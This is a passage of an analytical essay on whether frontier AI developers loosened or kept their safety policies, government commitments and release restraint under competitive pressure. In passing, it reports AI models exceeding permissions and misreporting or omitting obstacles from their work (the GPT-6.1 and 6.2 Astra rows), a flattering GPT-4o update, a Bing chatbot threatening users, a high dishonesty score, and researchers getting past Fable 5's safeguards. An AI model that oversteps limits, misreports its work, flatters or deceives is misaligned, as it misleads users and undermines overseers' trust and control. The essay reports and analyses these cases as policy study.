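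Anthropic reasons that progress of this kind would probably continue at the same rate instead of accelerating. That makes sense if the threshold is meant, as the company says, to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. It is less reassuring to someone worried about how much of the research AI does, since that share could grow a great deal without crossing the threshold. Under version 3, crossing the threshold would mainly bring more scrutiny, with a delay only in the cases listed in the appendix. Anthropic therefore had less reason to avoid crossing it than under the old policy, and difficulty in defining the threshold is a believable explanation for the repeated changes.

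At the same time, the company reduced access to its unredacted Risk Reports. It had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, but in July it narrowed this to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and its own growth. Other cleared staff would receive a lightly redacted version. The company also required itself to tell the public whenever it removed something from a report.

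### OpenAI's framework and its competitor clause

OpenAI has made fewer revisions. Its December 2023 framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

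Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, reduced the scale to two levels, High and Critical, and required OpenAI to assess whether its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It still required OpenAI to stop training any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. On this point, the framework is firmer than Anthropic's policy has been since February 2026.

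OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracked and planned to handle it through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It had rated several models, including o1, as medium for persuasion, one step below high, the score that would have blocked their release. There is little sign that the next model was about to reach high. But a high score would have been very hard to lower, because a filter can block questions about pathogens far more easily than it can block persuasive writing, which many customers pay for. In the same revision, OpenAI began to track AI self-improvement as a separate category.

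Version 2 introduced OpenAI's competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
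4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2025 clause, which let the company act when a competitor was only about to cross a threshold and did not require Anthropic to remain the safer of the two. Public acknowledgement would also let outsiders see when OpenAI had used the exception. But the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one may well add little risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet the worse the competitor behaves.

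Requiring a developer to be more careful than its competitor sets a minimum standard, but that standard can be very low. If a careless developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be the more careful company. Another developer with the same clause could then do the same. Both would still be more careful than the least careful company in the industry, but that company's safeguards would have determined how careful they had to be.

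In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by what each one allows, requests, demands, encourages, discourages or refuses. They found that OpenAI asked for tests of only a small minority of the risks in a large catalogue compiled at MIT, that the framework encouraged the release of models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and that it let the chief executive release more dangerous ones.

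The claim in the paper's title is true of any policy that its author can overrule, so it doesn't tell us much about OpenAI in particular. It also concerns only what the text guarantees, and OpenAI could carry out every safeguard without guaranteeing any of them. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards. The finding about the chief executive matters more, because the passages that sound strictest, including the halt at the Critical level, depend on leaders who can reject the advice of their own safety group.

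### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta's Frontier AI Framework and a draft of xAI's Risk Management Framework followed in February 2025.

| Developer | Main rules and changes | Where the rules leave room |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Added deceptive AI in February 2025. Added harmful manipulation, and safety reviews for some large internal uses, in September 2025. | Since February 2025, it has said that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
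| Meta | Promises not to release a model that poses a high risk and to stop developing one that poses a critical risk. | The critical level covers only catastrophes that the model would "uniquely" make possible, so an equally dangerous rival model could keep Meta's below it. |
| xAI | Replaced its draft in August 2025 with a policy that included numerical limits. | One limit allows a model to be dishonest in almost half the cases on a test of honesty. |

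Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the industry a year before Anthropic did. It also added manipulation to its list of risks five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, so the companies didn't all loosen the same rules. But by early 2026 the three leading developers had all said publicly, in different words, that their precautions could depend on what competitors did.

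### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause was that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It argued that the developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence policy, and that the world could end up more dangerous than if that developer had continued.

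The argument is plausible, and it is close to the pessimists' view that restraint by one company achieves little. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023. It considered dangerous competitors when it wrote the original footnote and decided that they would not be an excuse. It later changed the rule because it expected the rule to become harmful, though it conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

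The old policy also had an exception for that situation, in a clause of version 2.1 under which Anthropic could have lowered its requirements once a competitor was about to cross a threshold without proper safeguards. Version 3.0 also frees the company from waiting when no competitor is behaving recklessly but the required safeguards are too hard to build. The RAND example is about that second problem, as is much of Anthropic's worry about requirements it couldn't meet alone.

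Anthropic's better reason is that its original plan relied on government help that didn't come. It had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the danger would be obvious and governments would help impose safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, the test results were ambiguous, and the American government prioritized competitiveness and growth. A company can fairly reconsider a promise when the assumptions behind it fail, but Anthropic didn't make government help a condition of the promise in 2023. An employee or customer who read the policy would have understood that the company would pause except in an extreme emergency.

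This is the core of the accusation that Anthropic broke its word. Habryka based his accusation on what employees had told him, but the documents also support it. GovAI, which has no evident stake in proving him right, describes the earlier versions as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Karnofsky replies that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, but this doesn't really answer the accusation. The threat of a pause may have been a means of getting safeguards built early, as he says, but it could only work if people believed it. Anthropic encouraged that belief by singling out the commitment for the British government.

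Karnofsky has a stronger argument about the pressure that the old rule put on the people judging the tests. A company can more easily admit that its model is dangerous if the admission doesn't force it to stop. Version 3.0 requires such admissions, even when Anthropic believes that competitors are responsible for most of the risk. Whether they do more good than the old promise to stop depends on what governments and the public do with the information, and Anthropic itself said that their response had been slow.

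### Whether such a rule was ever a commitment

In 2023 Anthropic openly reserved the right to change its policy with board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it followed much the same procedure in 2026. One could conclude that nobody was entitled to rely on the commitment to pause, because the same document explained how to remove it.

Anthropic's procedure allowed it to remove the pause, but doing so still went against what readers had good reason to expect. If the company had only reserved the right to change its mind, it would have promised nothing. But it also said that it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test, and removing the pause altogether was not that kind of change.

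A rule like this can influence a company without binding it, because the company would lose staff and trust by changing the rule. Suppose that rewriting its policy would do Calder damage equivalent to $500 million. If following the policy means a three-week delay worth $200 million, Calder should keep it. If following it means a six-month halt worth $5 billion, Calder will come out ahead by rewriting it, even though the board was sincere when it adopted the policy.

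The example uses invented figures, but it fits the record quite well. Anthropic built the ASL-3 filters, at what it says was a reasonable cost. It narrowed the one part of the security standard that some of its staff thought unrealistic in the time they had. It changed the policy when faced with requirements that might have stopped the company for a long time. The example also suggests that a promise of this kind would be stronger if it were harder to change. Anthropic could give the Trust a veto, sign a contract with an outside auditor, or support a law that required the pause.

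### What the revisions mean for the forecasts

Pessimists expected developers to loosen a rule when it was about to delay them. Anthropic did so on a small scale eight days before ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits their forecast on a larger scale, although nobody outside the company can say how soon the old rule would have required a pause. The spread of competitor clauses also supports the pessimists, since companies were stating in advance that competition could override their precautions.

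The moderate forecast does better on rules that take up staff time and cause some inconvenience. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections through the rewrite, accepted the burden of proof in ambiguous cases, and strengthened outside review after the rewrite drew criticism. A company that cared only about appearances could have done less. A fair-minded outsider would probably accept some of Anthropic's reasons for other changes, such as the need to replace tests that no longer measured the danger well.

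The rules that became stricter mostly concern what a company must examine, argue and disclose, while those that became looser mostly concern when it must wait. This is evidence against the stronger moderate forecast, in which developers give up time or position, and it is especially strong because it comes from the company that moderates had most reason to trust. It is not decisive, because a developer may do more than its framework promises. In November 2026, as Scripps News reported, Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models, nine months after it had given up its general promise to pause.

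## Whether developers kept the promises they left in place

A developer's failure to keep a promise is harder to spot than a change to a safety rule, because outsiders can't find it by comparing two versions of the text. Someone has to notice that the developer didn't do what it promised. Two sets of promises that companies made to governments are the easiest to check, because many companies made the same ones.

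### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI was not among them. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would:

- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and bring in outside experts to help
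- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark audio and images that AI has generated
- publish a report with every significant new model, including its safety tests
- do research on social risks such as bias
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The text set no penalties and no deadline for the reports. It also covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, so on one reading a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to produce a report. The September signatories agreed to a wider version that covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

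Sixteen companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to follow them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a conditional pause. Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

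But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text allows its approach to "evolve" as long as it publishes its reasons. That exception also covers the promise to stop, so Anthropic could drop its general pause in 2026, explain why, and still claim to have kept the promise it made to governments in Seoul.

The promise to publish a framework on time was much easier to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

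### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and two co-authors, is the most careful check of whether companies kept those commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, agreed about three-quarters of the time, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

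The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed a year after the first group.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used, 17% or 23%. The averages differ only because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores.

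A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Apart from the commitment to publish reports, the companies never promised to show the public what they had done. This matters most for security, because describing defences in detail may help attackers get past them.

### Whether the costlier promises fared worse

If competition overrides caution whenever caution is burdensome, companies should keep easy promises more often than burdensome ones. The table uses Wang and colleagues' scores. Its last column averages the scores of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four frontier developers that signed. The ratings of each promise's burden are rough judgements.

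| Promise | Main cost to a developer | All 16 companies | Four frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated media | Engineering time | 92% | 100% |
| Publishing reports | Staff time and some bad publicity | 64% | 82% |
| Research on social risks | Researchers' time | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | Some commercial secrecy | 53% | 88% |
| Red-teaming | Experts' time, perhaps a later release | 35% | 83% |
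| Work on global problems | Little, since some of it sells | 35% | 50% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | Fairly small payments | 34% | 75% |
| Securing model weights | Heavy spending and slower research | 23% | 42% |

Weight security has the lowest score in both columns, as a pessimist would expect, but the other scores don't follow cost very closely. Rewards for reporting weaknesses are cheap, yet all 16 companies together scored about as badly on them as on red-teaming. The frontier developers scored as well on red-teaming as on publishing reports. The 92% for marking media is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and got most of those points automatically.

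Outside testing doesn't fit the cost explanation either. Eight companies documented red-teaming by outsiders, and seven documented doing their own. But only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every kind of risk the commitment lists.

Even the low score for security is ambiguous, because either secrecy or cost could explain it. Meta's zero is particularly hard to interpret, because the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

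A fairer comparison is between two promises to publish information. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for this gap, and both kinds of report take staff time, but a list of capabilities also advertises the model. This suggests that companies more readily keep promises that help them sell. However, all four frontier developers were among the five, so the gap comes from companies further from the frontier, some of which may have had few safety tests to report.

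Overall, these scores give the pessimists only modest support. They also cover a narrow range of sacrifices, since none of the eight commitments requires a developer to stop training or to give up anything like the computing power that OpenAI pledged to alignment research.

### What the report cards measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more ground and is more recent. Seven outside experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and graded nine companies in six areas. They had 37 indicators to guide them but could weigh these as they liked. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades. The frontier developers did as follows:

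| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D | F | D |

Most companies' grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment have improved since the first edition in 2024. That year, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But in the six months before summer 2026, only Meta's grade rose.

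The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Much of its money came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Elon Musk was an early donor. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The panel includes David Krueger, who has warned Canada's parliament about the AI race, and Sneha Revanur, whose group Encode campaigns for regulation. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a reader who opposes a ban would probably have chosen a different panel.

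The grades also don't show whether companies kept their promises, because reviewers judged them against an absolute standard of good practice. A company that made modest promises and kept every one would still do badly. DeepSeek got an F for its safety framework because it hadn't published one, so that grade doesn't show a broken promise. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true, and it didn't assess the security of model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

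SaferAI, a non-profit that works on governance and risk management, rates the frameworks themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from other high-risk industries, that cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute's own reviewers assigned the framework grades in the table, but they used SaferAI's indicators, so agreement between the two raters is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

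### Late and missing safety reports

Wang and colleagues' study, which stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, gave Google the point for publishing safety evaluations. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card. Google could hardly argue that the White House commitment didn't apply, because it announced that the model had debuted at the top of a public ranking "by a significant margin" (Kavukcuoglu 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). The newsletter Transformer, in *Google breaks its promises*, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

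Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model and a week after Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it was missing. One governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google had described the March release as experimental. It said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

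Since the White House text has no deadline, Google could claim to have kept the promise late. But a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model, and people could already use this model before its report came out. Writing the report sooner would have taken some staff time or delayed the release by a few weeks at most. If competition was the reason Google didn't wait, then competition outweighed a fairly small burden.

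OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. The White House commitment probably didn't require a report, because OpenAI was already selling more capable models. But developers who built products on GPT-4.1 would have found a report as useful as one on a frontier model.

xAI has the worst record of the frontier developers. It missed the deadline of 10 May 2025 that it had set itself for replacing its draft framework, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. It finished three months after that date and six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In July, between the missed deadline and the final framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities,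 but xAI didn't publish a model card until August.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after adopting its finished framework. The model scored 71.9% on the dishonesty test for which the framework set a limit of 50%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, whose publication draws on the Midas Project's tracking of broken promises, argues that losing control of a model is more dangerous when it acts for itself, as coding models often do. xAI's explanation is hard to accept because it could have written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier.

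### Disputes over what a rule covers

Two cases from February 2026 are harder to judge. In the first, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have required safeguards against the model working against its users or makers. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

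The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along. This is plausible but unproven, and Google may well have done the safety work without publishing it.

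In these cases the companies said that the promise didn't cover this model or this kind of release, and didn't admit to breaking it. Some of those readings are reasonable, but the company that wants to release the model also interprets the promise, and no outside body can settle the dispute before the release.

The law has only partly changed this. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Before it took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it, which left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise what the law could enforce. The law may also have given Anthropic a reason to keep the documents separate, since companies will be tempted to weaken their strictest promises if they can be fined for breaking them.

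### Promises kept at some cost

A list of lapses makes developers look worse than they are, because watchdogs record broken promises and hardly anyone records kept ones. Google, for example, was more careful with the original version of Deep Think. In May 2025, two months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". The mode was already scoring well on difficult mathematics and coding tests, so Google was holding back something customers would have wanted. But it was still in testing and may have needed more work anyway.

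Developers have a mixed record on outside testing. Four major developers agreed in November 2023 to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored, only these two got credit for sharing information with the government. A developer that lets officials test an unreleased model risks delay and embarrassment, so these agreements are better evidence of restraint than another report on what a model can do.

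Anthropic's limits on military use were the most expensive promise that a developer clearly kept. The company lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted military use. Its limits covered autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but they permit more than some of its supporters may have assumed. The Future of Life Institute recounts that journalists later pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The promise was fairly narrow, but the refusal is still real evidence of restraint, because Anthropic gave up revenue and political favour to keep it. It did not have to stop building more capable models.

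## Release decisions under competitive pressure

Anthropic lost one customer when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but a developer that holds back a finished model delays sales to all of its customers. Outsiders can at least see the release date, and people who lost an argument about it sometimes talk to reporters. Release decisions are therefore some of the best-documented choices developers have made between caution and speed.

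### Choosing the cases

Anyone who collects such decisions can easily pick the ones that suit their own forecast. The table below includes a decision only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone had raised a specific safety concern before the developer made its final choice.
- A rival made a competing move within about two months, or while the model was on hold.
- The developer, its staff or government officials have described the decision.

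| Case | Competitive pressure | Safety concern | What the developer did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding Claude back. | A capable chatbot might speed up the race. | Anthropic kept it for research until March 2023. | More than six months |
| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Google announced its own chatbot a day earlier. | An early user had complained of abusive replies. | Microsoft launched it, then shortened conversations. | None |
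| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's developer conference began a day later. | Staff objected to rushed tests. | OpenAI tested it in a week and launched on schedule. | None |
| o3, April 2025 | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks earlier. | Testers said they had only days. | OpenAI released it. | None known |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The same Google model was on sale. | Some testers thought its manner was slightly off. | OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days. | None |
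| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Google presented new models the same week. | It might help people make biological weapons. | Anthropic released it with ASL-3 safeguards. | None known |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Moonshot released a strong open-weight model that week. | Nobody can recall published weights. | OpenAI ran more tests. | About three weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. | It was unusually good at attacking software. | Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. | Open-ended |
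| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. | Amazon researchers got past a safeguard. | Anthropic kept it on sale until the government intervened. | 19 days, forced |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Anthropic was competing for the same business customers. | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its work. | OpenAI cancelled it. | Two and a half to seven weeks, until a replacement |
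| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Anthropic was about to list its shares. | It left obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra. | OpenAI released it with stricter cyber safeguards. | None known |

The condition about rivals has ruled out almost no cases since 2024, because some competitor is nearly always about to release something. For the same reason, a rival's launch just before a hasty release is only weak evidence that the launch caused the haste.

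The other conditions exclude two episodes that people often mention. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. The company put off work on advertising and other products and released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. A rival's launch can clearly change a developer's priorities quickly, but the published accounts were about product quality and market share and didn't report that OpenAI overrode a safety concern. The second episode is Meta's delay of a Muse model in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, briefly cited safety and security but didn't say who raised which concern or what Meta gave up.

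### Launches that went ahead

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Microsoft had already tested a version in India, where one user complained on a company forum in November 2022 that it was rude. The complaint doesn't prove that the people who set the launch date knew of the problem. After the launch, the chatbot threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, because long ones tended to trigger this kind of behavior. Microsoft could have launched with that limit and given up very little.

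OpenAI's release of GPT-4o fifteen months later is more useful evidence because the company by then had a written testing procedure, the Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply the framework, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. The framework called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates and outside auditors, if the risks seemed high enough. Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees.

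The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises what three sources told the Post. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI conceded the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said it had cut no corners. In Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledges that the timing was squeezed, and says that it was "just not the best way to do it" and that the team was rethinking its approach.

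The staff who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, so the haste probably didn't lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model. But OpenAI sent out party invitations before it had the test results, which left it little room to respond to a bad one. Two more weeks of testing would also have cost the company fairly little money, since it offered GPT-4o to users who paid nothing. It would mainly have lost the chance to upstage Google.

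The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that shortened safety testing had become routine at OpenAI. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said they found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, got less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

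The reply may be partly right. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, and a team that has tested several models knows where to look in the next one. But automation doesn't speed up every kind of test. People need time to invent new attacks, and the dangerous capabilities that emerged after two months are a reason to doubt that a few days are enough. Outsiders can also find problems later, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that month without a safety report, is a small example. CyberScoop reports that SplxAI, a firm that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it has some interest in finding problems.

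Later in April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. According to the company, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at the time. It released the update, began withdrawing it three days later and admitted that releasing it had been the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block future launches, even when the metrics looked good.

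Competition may have mattered less here than a habit of trusting numbers over testers' impressions. Customers' approval, which moderates count as a motive for care, worked against it because many people enjoy flattery. Customers complained only after the update made the flattery obvious.

In each of these cases, the developer would have lost little by waiting but went ahead with the release anyway. This counts against the moderate forecast, which depends on developers accepting larger losses. However, none of the companies seems to have believed that its release would be catastrophic. A manager who skips a week of tests on a model that everyone expects to pass might still hold back one that had failed.

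### Holding back before 2026

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until the following March. It used the model for safety research in the meantime and said it hadn't wanted to speed up the race. OpenAI reportedly heard about Anthropic's chatbot and rushed out ChatGPT.

In hindsight, this may be the most expensive delay on the list. ChatGPT became the name most people associate with AI, and Anthropic might have had that position. But Anthropic couldn't have known this in 2022, when nobody had shown that chatbots would attract a mass market. It might also have waited anyway, because it was a young company with few staff, little computing power and no experience running a consumer product. As Anthropic saw it at the time, it was giving up a head start of several months in a market that might turn out to be small. The delay also didn't prevent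 the race, because keeping the model private did not stop a rival from hearing about it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it had not established that the model needed them. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, participants with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered this score too low to show that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but too high to rule it out. Under a rule it had adopted the previous October, that uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards.

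That January, Anthropic's researchers had reported that a version of the ASL-3 classifiers raised computing use by about 24% and refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. The version for Opus 4 may have been cheaper to run. Even at 24%, the added cost would have been noticeable but far smaller than the cost of keeping the model off the market, and there is no sign that the release was delayed.

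Commercial motives explain less of this case than of most others. Hardly any customers want to buy a filter against questions about pathogens, and if Anthropic had left it off, nobody could have proved that decision wrong. Anthropic accepted a continuing expense because of a test result that it could have interpreted in a way that avoided the expense. But it had been preparing for that expense since 2023. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will pay for safeguards that are ready, but little evidence of what a developer will do if it has not prepared them.

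OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025. The first delay, in June, was an ordinary product delay. Altman said the researchers had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time. In July, a week before the planned release, he postponed it again for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back after release. During this second delay, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could achieve. They concluded that it still fell short of the High level. The company published the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

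The three-week delay did OpenAI little commercial harm, because it was giving the model away and its paid products were better. OpenAI may also have had a business reason to wait, since Moonshot had just released Kimi K2 and OpenAI would not have wanted its own model to look worse. But the researchers' experiment is evidence that OpenAI used at least some of the time for safety. A developer can withdraw a bad update from its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it can't recall open weights, so it makes sense that the extra testing went to the open-weight release.

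### One model sold under two names

In 2026 Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. On 9 June it released the successor, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the arrangement. Also on 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards.

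Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 helps to separate safety from scarce computing power as reasons for restricting a release. A company that can't serve many users has a reason to limit a release regardless of the danger, and that might explain part of the restriction on Mythos Preview. A shortage can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 while selling Fable 5, since answering a question takes roughly the same computing power under either name. Computing power may still have been short. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance, and after a week they had to buy credits. But that limit applied to the safer product, so the difference in access between the two must be due to the safeguards.

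Selling the model as Fable 5 also greatly reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by restricting Mythos 5. The lost sales were mainly to people who wanted the model's hacking skills, including honest security researchers outside the partnership. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which made the model somewhat less convenient for other customers, and many users complained. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

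Three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both products for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

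The government acted because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic considered the episode a misunderstanding.

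Anthropic didn't choose the suspension, so it shouldn't count as a long step up the scale of restraint. When officials raised a safety concern about Fable 5, its best public model, the company chose to keep selling it. Officials had spent much of that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report described in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Amodei took part in three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem. The administration had also tried and failed to stop the release beforehand, Axios reported in an article quoted by 9to5Mac.

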